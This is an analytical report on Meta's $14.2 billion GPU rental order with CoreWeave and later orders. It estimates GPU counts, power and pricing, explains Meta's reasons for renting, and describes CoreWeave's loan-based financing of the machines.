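Nvidia doesn't list a price for its GB200 rack. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that each one costs $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the building, power and cooling equipment around it, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

A GB300 rack probably costs more. TechInformed reported that IREN, a data centre company, agreed to buy $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment from Dell when it signed a GB300 contract with Microsoft. The Microsoft contract covers about 200 megawatts of computing equipment, enough for at most about 1,500 racks. If the Dell purchase covers all of that equipment, IREN is paying at least $3.8 million per rack, or more than $50,000 per GPU.

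### From dollars to GPUs

The number of GPUs follows from a short formula:

number of GPUs = contract value ÷ (price per GPU-hour × hours in the term)

The contract lasts a little over six years, but CoreWeave needs time to install the machines, so five years, or 43,800 hours, is a reasonable guess for how long Meta will have the average GPU. At $3 an hour, each GPU costs Meta $131,400 over that time, so $14.2 billion pays for about 108,000 GPUs, or 1,500 racks. This assumes the order is take-or-pay, so Meta pays for idle hours too.

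The price is the least certain part of this calculation. The best evidence for it is three contracts Microsoft signed with other neoclouds between September and November 2025, all for GB300s.

Nscale, a British company, agreed to provide about 200,000 GPUs. The contract is worth about $23 billion, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Neocloud Deals Cross $60 Billion in AI Spending Frenzy* (2025). That works out at $2.63 per GPU-hour, assuming a five-year term.

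Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, got a higher price. Its five-year contract commits Microsoft to pay up to $17.4 billion regardless of use, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). The contract can grow to $19.4 billion, which Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* reports would cover "more than 100,000" GB300s. The price is therefore at most $4.43 per GPU-hour, or $3.97 if the smaller sum buys the same number of chips.

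IREN's contract with Microsoft is worth about $9.7 billion over five years. Its 200 megawatts could run at most about 109,000 GPUs, so Microsoft is paying at least $2.03 per GPU-hour. The actual price is probably a good deal higher, because storage and networking also use some of that power.

The table applies these prices to Meta's order.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPUs | Racks | Power with cooling |
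|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 130,000 | 1,800 | 275 megawatts |
| $2.63 (Nscale) | 123,000 | 1,700 | 262 megawatts |
| $3.00 | 108,000 | 1,500 | 229 megawatts |
| $4.00 (close to Nebius at $17.4 billion) | 81,000 | 1,130 | 172 megawatts |
| $4.43 (Nebius at $19.4 billion) | 73,000 | 1,020 | 155 megawatts |

A price much below $2.50 is unlikely because CoreWeave would probably lose money. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs a large hyperscaler $2.31 an hour, including electricity and the cost of capital, and CoreWeave's borrowing costs are higher. At $2.31 an hour, $14.2 billion would buy five years' use of 140,000 GPUs, which is a rough ceiling.

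A training run of 4 × 10^25 operations would take 32,000 older GPUs about five weeks. A GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit format, so 108,000 of them working at 40% of their peak would finish the same run in a little over four days. In practice, Meta's GPUs may be in several data centres, and many may be running inference instead.

### Checking the power and the cost

The estimate of 229 megawatts for 108,000 GPUs uses SemiAnalysis' average power per GPU. Two planned sites would need slightly more. Nscale (2025) plans to put about 104,000 GB300s in a 240-megawatt campus in Texas, or 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, and 23,000 in a 50-megawatt site near London, or 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. At those rates, Meta's order would need 235 to 250 megawatts.

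Comparing contracts by dollars per megawatt avoids guessing the price of a GPU-hour. *Nebius' Monster Microsoft Deal Fuels Further Expansion* (Matsumoto, 2025) puts the site Nebius is using to serve Microsoft at 300 megawatts. If Microsoft takes all of it, it is paying $58 million per megawatt over five years, and $14.2 billion would buy 245 megawatts on the same terms. IREN's contract comes to about $48.5 million per megawatt, which would give Meta 293 megawatts, not counting power for cooling. In the quarter when Meta signed, CoreWeave's own revenue came to about $9.2 million a year for each active megawatt. At that rate, Meta's order would use about 310 megawatts, although many of CoreWeave's machines were older and some of its active power wasn't yet producing revenue. These comparisons suggest that 230 megawatts may be a little low.

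CoreWeave's backlog is a much less useful check. In that quarter, it had a $55.6 billion backlog and 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power, or $19 million per megawatt. At 229 megawatts, Meta's order would come to $62 million per megawatt, more than three times as much. At the backlog's average, Meta's order would need about 740 megawatts, enough for roughly 350,000 GB300s at 93 cents an hour each. That is well under half of what they cost to own, so the average can't be a guide to Meta's price. The average is probably low because CoreWeave had secured a lot of power that it hadn't yet sold. The backlog also leaves out whatever customers had already paid for on older contracts.

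The ratio has since risen to about $29 million per megawatt. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power in the third quarter of 2026, with over 1.7 gigawatts active. The company has presumably sold a larger share of its power, or charged more for it.

Construction costs are a better test. At Bernstein's estimate of $5.9 million each, 1,500 racks would cost $8.9 billion. Its estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt gives $8 billion for 229 megawatts. Either way, CoreWeave would have $5 billion to $6 billion left for electricity, staff, interest and profit. Electricity would be one of the smaller expenses, at about $600 million over five years, assuming 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Interest would be much larger, since CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy the racks.

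Nvidia's figure is much higher, at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which would put the cost at $11 billion to $14 billion. The contract would then barely cover construction, although the buildings and power equipment should outlast it. Bernstein thinks Nvidia was probably referring to later, more expensive chips. If so, the lower estimate is more relevant to GB300s, and a price of about $3 would leave CoreWeave a plausible margin.

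### What would change the estimate

The biggest uncertainty after the price is when the GPUs start running. At $3 an hour, Meta's money buys 4.7 billion GPU-hours, so the number of GPUs depends on how long each one runs. If every GPU had started on the day Meta signed and run until 14 December 2031, the contract would cover 87,000 GPUs. If the average GPU runs for four years, it would cover 135,000. Staggered delivery is normal for such contracts. Nebius and IREN planned to deliver Microsoft's capacity in stages, and Nscale's sites were due to start at different times between early 2026 and early 2027.

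Meta's payments may also cover storage, networking and support. If a tenth of the money goes to these services, the estimate at $3 per GPU-hour falls to about 97,000 GPUs. The prices from Microsoft's contracts probably already include some of these services, so making the same deduction from estimates based on those prices would count them twice.

A customer who pays early can also usually get a lower price, because the supplier has to borrow less. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius almost $7 billion upfront, about 40% of the committed total. If Meta is paying mostly month by month, a comparable deal would cost it more per hour and cover fewer GPUs.

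Some of the later machines may be newer than the GB300, since Nvidia releases new chips about once a year. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers were already running Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, by November 2026, and that further generations were due in 2027 and 2028. CoreWeave also had Vera Rubin racks online by that November.

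If half of Meta's money went to newer GPUs at $6 an hour, the order would cover about 81,000 GPUs instead of 108,000. Meta might still get more computing, because a newer chip can do more work, so the number of GPUs is a good measure of computing only when the chips are the same.

### Rental prices since September 2025

GPU rental prices have risen a lot since Meta signed, even for old chips. This surprised many investors, who had expected a GPU to earn less each year as faster ones came out.

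On Nvidia's results call on 17 November 2026, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that rents for the B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. According to *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, a Chinese report on the call by 王 and 谭 (2026), customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, which are several years older, at up to twice the original price. Kress said this was because AI models had become cheaper to use, so people used them far more. Nvidia benefits if customers believe that its chips hold their value, but others in the market also describe a shortage. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a review of GPU clouds, that "GPU supply has gone to zero".

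CoreWeave's management gave similar figures, according to Global Data Center Hub. The company raised prices across its products by about 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later that quarter, for a total increase of about 37.5%. Prices for its Hopper chips and the even older Ampere chips were 30% to 50% higher than in the previous quarter.

The direction of rental prices is clearer than their level. In mid-October 2026, the H100, a Hopper chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of neocloud transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

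The gap is wider for newer chips. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks more than 35 cloud companies, listed B300s from $3.51 an hour and GB300s from $4.31 in early September. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85. Prices almost certainly didn't triple in under three months. The first figures are the cheapest listings, which may not have had any chips available, and the later one is an "implied" price from a different source.

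At $10.85 an hour, $14.2 billion would pay for only 30,000 GPUs for five years. That comparison makes Meta's deal look better than it was, because a customer who commits to years of payments for tens of thousands of GPUs pays much less per hour than one who rents a few at short notice.

Kress's 60% is a more reasonable basis. If Meta fixed its price at $3 and a similar contract would now cost $4.80, the computing it bought for $14.2 billion would cost $22.7 billion today. Meta can't freely sublet the machines, so it benefits by using them, or by not having to rent others at the new price. CoreWeave can't charge more for this capacity until the contract ends, unless the order form lets it adjust the price. Meta's option to buy more could be valuable for the same reason, but only if its price was also fixed in 2025.

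But Meta must pay until the end of 2031, and today's prices depend on a shortage that may not last. If the market price stayed at $4.80 for the first two years of a five-year term and then fell to $1.80 for the other three, it would average $3, and Meta would have gained nothing by fixing its price.

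## Why does Meta rent computing as well as build it?

Meta rents mainly because it can get rented computing running sooner than its own. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, gave investors that reason in January 2026. Outsiders have suggested other reasons, including scarce electricity and a wish to spread the cost. These may have mattered too, but they explain the CoreWeave order less well.

### How much Meta builds

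The September 2025 order is small next to what Meta spends on its own equipment. Meta's capital expenditure was about $72 billion in 2025. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), and it spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, Meta spends $14.2 billion, the value of the order, about every five weeks.

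To meet its forecast, Meta would also have to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three months of 2026. Its capital expenditure was $50.9 billion in the first half of the year, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, so the total by the end of September was about $86 billion.

Meta has given no figure for 2027. In October 2026 it was still working on its budget and planned to keep investing substantially, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

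Meta's largest project is Hyperion, a campus of nearly 4,000 acres in Louisiana, according to *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that Hyperion could eventually grow to five gigawatts and that Prometheus, a campus in Ohio, would reach one gigawatt. In July 2026 Meta announced a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas, which it is developing with the asset manager BlackRock and which Zuckerberg mentioned on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The El Paso data centre alone would have more than four times the 230 megawatts that the September 2025 order probably needs.

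Building and renting overlap. Meta leases some data centres from other companies and can install its own servers in them. Under a cloud contract like CoreWeave's, the supplier owns and runs the servers as well. Meta counts cloud payments as running expenses, so the capital expenditure figures above generally don't include them.

They do show up in the future payments that Meta discloses every quarter, which the table gives at three dates in 2026. The March figures come from *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in one of Meta's filings, and the June figures from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026). The September figures come from a Chinese summary, 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026).

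| | 31 March | 30 June | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that haven't started yet | $182.9 billion | about $279 billion | $355.7 billion |
| Other commitments Meta can't cancel | $237.7 billion | $349.3 billion | $454.5 billion |

Both rows nearly doubled in six months. Much of the latest rise in leases came in July, when Meta signed about $68 billion of data centre leases. Most of the $454.5 billion is for AI infrastructure, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). Rented cloud capacity is one of the main items, along with servers, network equipment and data centres, but Meta doesn't publish how much goes to each.

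Meta's two big CoreWeave orders, from September 2025 and March 2026, total about $35 billion. Even if Meta had paid none of that yet, it would be less than 8% of the $454.5 billion. Meta probably counts the orders in this row, which would mean it regards them as contracts it can't cancel. This fits the reading that Meta has no right to leave CoreWeave at will.

### Speed

In October 2025, about five weeks after the CoreWeave order, Meta (2025) told investors that it would both build its own infrastructure and contract with cloud providers. Li explained in January 2026 that Meta was already short of computing, and that much of its capital expenditure was for capacity that wouldn't come online until 2027 or later. Meta had signed cloud deals "to enable us to bring capacity online more quickly this year", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Meta’s latest results show diversification of datacentre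 capacity strategy* (2026). Li also said that Meta builds its own data centres because they allow more customisation and are more efficient in the long run.

Meta's stated reason for renting is speed, and the timing supports it. But its orders from CoreWeave run until the end of 2031 and the end of 2032, while a company that only needed to fill a gap until 2027 would ideally rent for a year or two.

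Meta probably accepted a long contract because it couldn't get so much new equipment so early on a short one. CoreWeave has to buy the chips with borrowed money, and it would be taking a large risk if its customer could leave after two years. Meta may not have minded the long commitment much, because it expects to stay short of computing. In July 2026, Li told an analyst she expected Meta to still have too little computing in 2027 for all its profitable uses.

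Renting isn't always quick, either. Li said it was fastest when the supplier already had capacity set up. CoreWeave's late data centre in 2025 showed that cloud customers can also have to wait for construction. The time Meta saves by renting is the difference between CoreWeave's delays and Meta's own, and neither company has published enough to calculate it.

### Electricity

In her January comments, Li talked about limited capacity and the supply of servers, memory and storage. She didn't give a lack of electricity as the reason for the cloud deals, though scarce power is a popular explanation for deals like this one. Stan, for example, argues that AI companies now measure their ambitions in electricity rather than chips, and that Meta is contracting for power on the scale of national grid planning.

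There is some evidence that Meta rents computing partly to get electricity sooner. Its leases include energy facilities as well as data centres, and its commitments include buying electricity. A supplier that already has a grid connection can save a customer years of waiting for one.

But a shortage of power would explain only why Meta uses other companies' sites. Meta could lease a building with a grid connection and fill it with its own GPUs, as it does elsewhere. For Meta to rent the GPUs too, something else must be scarce, such as the chips or the staff to install them. CoreWeave says it can have new servers ready two weeks after delivery, and it buys from Nvidia in large quantities, so it may well have been able to offer Meta power, chips and installation staff together.

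### Flexibility

Companies often rent equipment so that they can stop paying for it when they no longer need it. Meta got very little of this flexibility from CoreWeave, since it apparently has to pay until December 2031 whether or not it uses the machines.

The contract gave Meta an option to buy more computing, which it could have let lapse. Meta also won't own any old chips when the contract ends. That probably looked like a benefit in September 2025, but rents for older chips have risen since, so CoreWeave may benefit from getting them back. Some of Meta's building leases are a longer commitment, lasting up to 30 years.

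Meta has also described a different kind of flexibility. In October 2026 it said that its computing let it shift between its core business, new products and training AI models, according to 第一财经's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Meta can move work around within a large pool of GPUs whether it rents or owns them, so this flexibility isn't a reason to rent.

### Spreading the cost

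If Meta had built the capacity in the September 2025 order, it would have paid perhaps $8 billion to $9 billion for the racks, buildings and power equipment, most of it before the machines were running. By renting, it pays up to $14.2 billion over a little more than six years, or about $2.3 billion a year. The total is higher because it also covers CoreWeave's running costs and interest.

Some analysts think off-balance-sheet financing is a large part of the appeal of renting. Larry McDonald, a Wall Street strategist quoted by 金融界, estimates that Meta's use of it has grown from about $35 billion to about $600 billion. He argues that it reduces the effect of AI spending on free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure. Meta hasn't given this as a reason for renting from CoreWeave.

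Spreading the cost probably wasn't Meta's main reason for renting in September 2025. Its free cash flow that quarter was $10.6 billion, and an extra $8 billion or so would have raised its capital expenditure for the year by only about 11%. Meta can also borrow much more cheaply than CoreWeave, so if it only wanted to spread the cost, it would do better to issue its own bonds than to pay CoreWeave enough to cover a higher interest rate.

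The argument has become stronger since then. Meta's free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third. In the second quarter it issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt and bought back no shares, compared with more than $10 billion of buybacks a year earlier. Li said the company had deliberately moved towards using more debt for long-lived projects. In October it announced a new class of non-voting shares that it could sell to raise money. It also faces a settlement with state attorneys general of up to about $18.6 billion, most of it spread over ten years, and a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico that it plans to appeal.

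Even so, Meta isn't desperate for cash. At the end of June it had $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities and $83.7 billion of debt. And renting only postpones the bills. Meta has $121.4 billion of commitments it can't cancel falling due in 2027, up from the $81.7 billion reported three months earlier.

### The $21 billion order

Meta placed another order with CoreWeave on 31 March 2026, which CoreWeave announced on 9 April. Under the order, worth about $21 billion, Meta gets new capacity through 20 December 2032 and exercises an existing option for additional capacity through 10 April 2032. CoreWeave didn't say how the $21 billion is split between the two.

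The option may well be the one from September 2025, since Meta got the right then to buy more capacity through 2032. But CoreWeave says only that the option came from "a previous order form". Meta had been a customer for almost two years before the September order, and an earlier order could also have included an option.

If it is the same option, Meta used at least part of it after only six months. The rise in GPU rents would help explain this if the price was fixed in 2025. It would also mean that Meta still wanted more of the same service after seeing CoreWeave's first few months of work on the order, though some of the ordered capacity may not have been running yet.

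The two orders total about $35.2 billion. They don't seem to overlap, because the $14.2 billion was Meta's initial commitment and didn't include the option. But one of the two figures is a maximum and the other is approximate, and the total leaves out anything Meta ordered before September 2025.

CoreWeave (2026) said in its press release that Meta would use the capacity to scale up inference. CoreWeave plans to spread the machines over several locations, and they will include some of the first installations of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. CoreWeave didn't give a purpose for the September 2025 order in its filing, so that order can't be assumed to be for inference too.

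Renting makes sense for inference because, unlike a large training run, it doesn't need one enormous cluster. Meta can buy capacity for it in pieces from whoever has space and keep training for its own sites, such as the one in Louisiana. Meta hasn't said that it divides the work this way; the division is deduced from how the technology works. The press release also refers to Meta's "development and deployment of AI", which could include some training.

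### Nebius and Crusoe

CoreWeave is one of several companies that rent computing to Meta. In November 2025 Nebius, the Dutch neocloud that also supplies Microsoft, announced a five-year contract with Meta worth about $3 billion. In March 2026 it announced another, worth up to $27 billion. Of that, $12 billion is for capacity dedicated to Meta. The other $15 billion is a maximum, because Nebius plans to offer this capacity to other customers and Meta has agreed to buy what is left.

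Meta's latest filing seems to include this second part. According to 金融界, Meta has promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over the next five years, an amount that may fall if the provider resells the capacity to others. The figure is close to CoreWeave's $14.2 billion, but the terms are quite different.

In practice, the Nebius arrangement works more like a guarantee than a source of flexibility for Meta, even though Meta may never have to pay the full amount. Meta pays little when computing is scarce, because other customers take the capacity, but has to buy it in a glut, when nobody else wants it. Meta presumably got something in return, perhaps a better price or earlier delivery on the dedicated part.

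Meta's deals with Crusoe, an American data centre company, could be larger than any of these. Stan, citing a June 2026 Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says they would give Meta about 1.6 gigawatts across two sites, in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. That is about seven times the estimated capacity of the September 2025 CoreWeave order.

The dollar value of those gigawatts is hard to estimate. If Crusoe provides the GPUs as well as the buildings, and charges as much per megawatt as CoreWeave probably does, the contracts would be worth about $100 billion over a term the same length as the September 2025 order's. If Meta brings its own GPUs, they would be worth far less. Crusoe has also built or is building campuses for Oracle, Microsoft and Google, so Meta has to compete with them for its attention.

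Using several suppliers makes Meta less vulnerable to any one of them being late or going bankrupt. It also gives Meta more bargaining power, though not much while computing is this scarce.

### Meta's plan to sell computing

In July 2026 it became clear that Meta might also sell computing. On the results call of 29 July, Zuckerberg listed "potentially selling compute directly" among the services that Meta could offer businesses. He said Meta was getting many offers for its computing at well above what it had paid. CoreWeave's shares fell on the news that Meta planned to sell computing. Investors had reason to worry that a major customer might need less from CoreWeave and start competing with it.

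Meta may be considering selling computing because it bought too much. Li said on the same call that Meta didn't have enough computing for all its profitable uses. If so, it is odd that it would consider selling any. Meta's profits were also under pressure because its costs had risen 55% in a year, and its shares fell as much as 10% that evening. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent out whatever computing they don't need, and analysts on the call asked why Meta didn't do the same.

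The other reading is that Meta is adding a business, which is how Zuckerberg presented it. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all of the computing for a short-term profit, and that Meta expected a much higher margin from "selling intelligence", meaning AI services that run on its machines. Meta had already begun to sell access to its Muse models through an API, which lets other companies' software use them.

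The second reading fits the evidence better so far. A company that thought it had overbought would probably slow down, but Meta's future leases and other commitments grew by about $180 billion in the three months after June. The offers above cost also suggest that buyers were short of computing, although Zuckerberg didn't say who made them or how large they were. Both readings could be partly right. A business that sells computing would let Meta sell its surplus if its own AI products disappoint, which makes it less risky to keep buying.

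Meta can't freely resell the computing it rents from CoreWeave. Section 3(c) of the master services agreement forbids Meta to rent out, lease or distribute the service, or to transfer its rights, without CoreWeave's written approval. Section 2(a) also limits Meta to using the service for its own business operations. CoreWeave could agree to a resale, perhaps for a fee, and the unpublished order forms could have different terms.

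The ban still leaves Meta ways to sell computing. Meta could move its own inference work onto CoreWeave's machines and rent out the GPUs this frees up in its own data centres. It can probably also use CoreWeave's machines to run models that it sells through its API, because customers would be paying for the models' answers and would not control the GPUs. CoreWeave could argue that this counts as distributing its service, but the argument would be awkward because CoreWeave itself announced an order for Meta's inference work. So the clause mainly stops Meta from offering CoreWeave's GPUs to CoreWeave's other customers at a lower price.

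As of late October 2026, selling computing directly still seems to have been only a plan, though Zuckerberg had promised more details soon. EconoTimes's coverage of the third-quarter results lists transaction fees, subscriptions and business services as the ways Meta might earn money directly from AI, but doesn't mention renting out GPUs. By then, Meta had put more effort into products that use computing. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse personal agents in the first month and a half, and about a quarter of them used an agent on a given day.

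## How does CoreWeave pay for the machines before Meta pays for their use?

CoreWeave mainly borrows the money, using Meta's promise to pay as security. An $8.5 billion loan facility from March 2026 appears to fund the September 2025 order. It has a much better credit rating than CoreWeave because Meta is the customer. CoreWeave also raises cash from bonds, equipment makers and customers who pay early.

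### Spending first, earning later

The equipment, buildings and power supply for Meta's order probably cost $8 billion to $9 billion, while Meta pays at most about $2.3 billion in an average year. CoreWeave therefore has to spend more than three years' worth of fees to get the whole order running. Installing the machines in stages helps a little, because the first ones earn fees while CoreWeave is still buying the rest.

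The rest of the company has the same problem. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's operations brought in $3.0 billion of cash, while the company spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). At the end of March it had $9.6 billion of construction in progress. Customers had committed to buy another $98.8 billion of computing, but CoreWeave expected to earn only 36% of that within two years and a quarter of it after more than four.

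### The loan behind Meta's order

CoreWeave announced the $8.5 billion loan on 31 March 2026 without naming the customer. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the loan is mainly to pay for the equipment needed to perform "a customer contract".

The link to Meta comes from Bloomberg. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Seeks $8.5B Loan as AI Infrastructure Debt Piles Up* (2026), Bloomberg reported in February that two Meta contracts would support the loan: the one worth up to $14.2 billion and a separate agreement worth more than $5 billion, signed earlier in 2026. Together they match the total of at least $19 billion that Bloomberg gave when the loan closed. These reports rely on unnamed sources, but the amounts are specific, and few of CoreWeave's customers could have supported such a high credit rating.

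Meta's $21 billion order probably isn't part of the loan's security. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) on the order, the companies signed it on 31 March, which was a day after the loan agreement. If the $5 billion agreement is separate from the $21 billion order, Meta committed to about $40 billion of CoreWeave's computing in just over six months.

| | The $8.5 billion loan |
|---|---|
| Amount available | about $7.5 billion at first, then up to $8.5 billion |
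| Interest on the floating-rate part (about $4.5 billion) | SOFR plus 2.25 percentage points |
| Interest on the fixed-rate part (about $4.0 billion) | about 5.9% |
| Credit ratings | A3 from Moody's, A (low) from DBRS |
| Last date for drawing money | June 2027 |
| Final repayment | 31 March 2032 |

SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, is a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight. The borrower must hedge at least 95% of the floating-rate debt it expects to have after the drawing period, so changes in SOFR should matter little after that. CoreWeave put the loan's effective interest rate at 7% in March 2026.

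Moody's rated the loan six steps above Ba3, the rating that BondbloX, a bond-trading service, lists for CoreWeave itself. This puts the loan well inside investment grade, the range of ratings for borrowers unlikely to default. CoreWeave described the loan as the first investment-grade financing secured on this type of computing equipment and a customer contract. BondbloX reported that lenders had expected Meta's strong credit to support the rating.

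### From the first draw to the last repayment

The loan is a delayed draw term loan, which the borrower takes in instalments as it buys equipment. The borrower is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, and the lenders have a claim on substantially all its assets and on CoreWeave's shares in it. CoreWeave assigned its OpenAI contract to a subsidiary for an earlier loan, and presumably did the same with Meta's order.

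The subsidiary can draw on the loan until June 2027, up to an amount that depends on the price of the equipment and on a forecast of whether the customer's fees will cover the debt. It pays interest on what it has drawn and a fee of 0.5% a year on the rest. By 31 March, a day after signing, it had drawn $1.26 billion. CoreWeave had probably bought some of the machines with other money and was using the loan to reimburse itself.

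Monthly repayments start after June 2027 at the latest. They can start earlier for a data centre that misses its delivery deadline. A delay could therefore leave the subsidiary repaying the loan on machines that Meta isn't paying for yet.

Once the machines are running, Meta's fees cover the debt payments before CoreWeave receives the rest. In a typical loan of this kind, the customer pays into accounts at a depositary bank (here U.S. Bank), and the money goes first to running costs, then to interest and repayments, and finally to the parent company. CoreWeave's subsidiary must hold enough cash for about three months of debt payments and operating expenses, and the loan agreement restricts its dividends.

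From mid-2027, the subsidiary must also keep a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.15. This ratio is usually a borrower's income after operating costs, divided by the interest and principal due over the same period. At 1.15, income could fall by about 13% and still cover the payments.

If the fees stop, the lenders can take the subsidiary and its machines, but they generally can't pursue CoreWeave for any remaining debt. CoreWeave guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts", a term that normally covers misconduct such as fraud.

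CoreWeave's lenders got stricter terms on the loan for its OpenAI contract. The parent company guarantees the loan, and the coverage ratio must be at least 1.40 from October 2027. CoreWeave also needs a lead bank's consent for material changes to the customer contract, as long as that bank still holds more than half of its original share of the loan. If the loan for the Meta contract has a similar term, CoreWeave would need consent to give Meta a discount or a new delivery schedule.

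### Why lenders need section 15(e)

This structure works only if Meta owes its fees to the subsidiary. But Meta signed its master services agreement with the parent company, and under section 15(e) neither side can transfer its rights without the other's written consent. Neither side can withhold that consent unreasonably.

Under the section, it is unreasonable for Meta to refuse to let CoreWeave assign an order to an affiliate for financing if the affiliate passes Meta's checks on new suppliers. CoreWeave and Meta agreed to this in December 2023, so CoreWeave was preparing to borrow against Meta's orders long before the $14.2 billion one.

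Without an assignment, the lenders could have a claim on the machines but not on the contract that pays for them. If the parent company went bankrupt, its other creditors would compete for Meta's fees. The clause also stops Meta from demanding concessions, such as a lower price, in exchange for its consent when CoreWeave needs to close a loan.

The assignment may also make it harder for Meta to leave if the parent company goes bankrupt. Meta can terminate if the "other Party" becomes the subject of bankruptcy proceedings, and for an assigned order that party is arguably the subsidiary. Meta could argue that the parent is still a party to the main agreement.

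Other terms of the agreement help lenders too. CoreWeave owns the equipment, and Meta has no right to any of it, so the lenders don't have to compete with Meta for their collateral. Meta also can't withhold its fees during a dispute.

The financing rule covers only affiliates, so lenders who wanted to move the contract to another cloud company would still need Meta's consent under the general rule. They could try to sell the whole subsidiary instead, but Meta might be able to end the contract if the buyer was one of its direct competitors. The lenders also aren't fully protected from CoreWeave's troubles, because the subsidiary presumably relies on CoreWeave's staff to run its machines. If CoreWeave failed and the service stopped, Meta could stop paying.

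### What the debt costs

Consider a tenth of Meta's order. The equipment costs about $850 million, and a tenth of $14.2 billion over five years is $284 million a year. Suppose CoreWeave borrows the full $850 million at an interest rate r and repays it in five equal yearly payments:

yearly payment = $850 million × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−5)

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Left from Meta's $284 million | Most CoreWeave can spend on operations with a ratio of 1.15 |
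|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $207 million | $77 million | $46 million |
| 8% | $213 million | $71 million | $39 million |
| 15% | $254 million | $30 million | nothing |

Electricity would take about $12 million a year of what is left, and staff, repairs and any rent also have to come out of it. The deal works at 8% if CoreWeave keeps its costs down, but at 15% it would break the 1.15 rule even if the machines cost nothing to run.

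Both ends of the table are realistic for CoreWeave, which reported an effective rate of 15% on its oldest delayed draw loan still outstanding in March 2026 and 7% on the Meta loan.

The actual loan probably leaves a wider margin between fees and repayments than the example does. Repaying $8.5 billion over five years at 7% would take about $2.1 billion a year, while $19 billion of fees over the same period would bring in $3.8 billion a year. But contracts of that size would need more equipment, perhaps $11 billion worth at the same cost per dollar of fees. CoreWeave would have to get the other $3 billion or so elsewhere.

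Meta's credit accounts for much of the low rate. In May 2026, CoreWeave closed a $3.1 billion loan with the same lead arrangers and a similar structure, but the two customers behind it didn't have investment-grade ratings. Friedman points out in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that that loan's interest margin was 2.25 percentage points higher.

A further $2.6 billion loan in August was more expensive still. According to CoreWeave, the margin was 5.5 points, compared with 4 points on the OpenAI loan from July 2025. The customer contracts behind the August loan end before the loan does, and the parent company guarantees the debt, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

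| Loan | Customers | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI | 4 points |
| March 2026 | Meta, according to Bloomberg | 2.25 points |
| May 2026 | two large companies without investment-grade ratings | 4.5 points |
| August 2026 | several, on shorter contracts | 5.5 points |

Lenders may have become more cautious about CoreWeave over the summer too, so the type of customer doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference.

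### Bonds and prepayments

Unsecured bonds are more flexible for CoreWeave. The parent company can spend the money on anything, including deposits on chips for which it has no customer yet, and it usually repays the principal only when the bonds mature. But bondholders have no claim on particular machines, and the subsidiaries use customers' fees to pay their own lenders first.

S&P Global Ratings' *Research Update* (2025) rated CoreWeave's unsecured notes B, one step below the company's B+ rating. It also gave them a recovery rating of 5, which means holders could expect to get back 10% to 30% of their money after a default. In March 2026, CoreWeave's ordinary unsecured notes had an effective interest rate of about 10%.

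Unsecured borrowing has since become too expensive for CoreWeave. With yields on some of its bonds above 16%, it has ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that new debt would be tied to customer contracts, according to Wheatley.

CoreWeave's convertible notes, which holders can exchange for shares, are a cheaper form of debt. They had an effective interest rate of only 2% in March 2026, but existing shareholders may later own a smaller part of the company if holders make the exchange. Luke Yang, a Morningstar analyst, told Fortune (2026) that CoreWeave was using delayed draw loans, corporate bonds and convertible notes for its Meta deal that spring. Equipment makers had also lent it $4.7 billion by the end of March.

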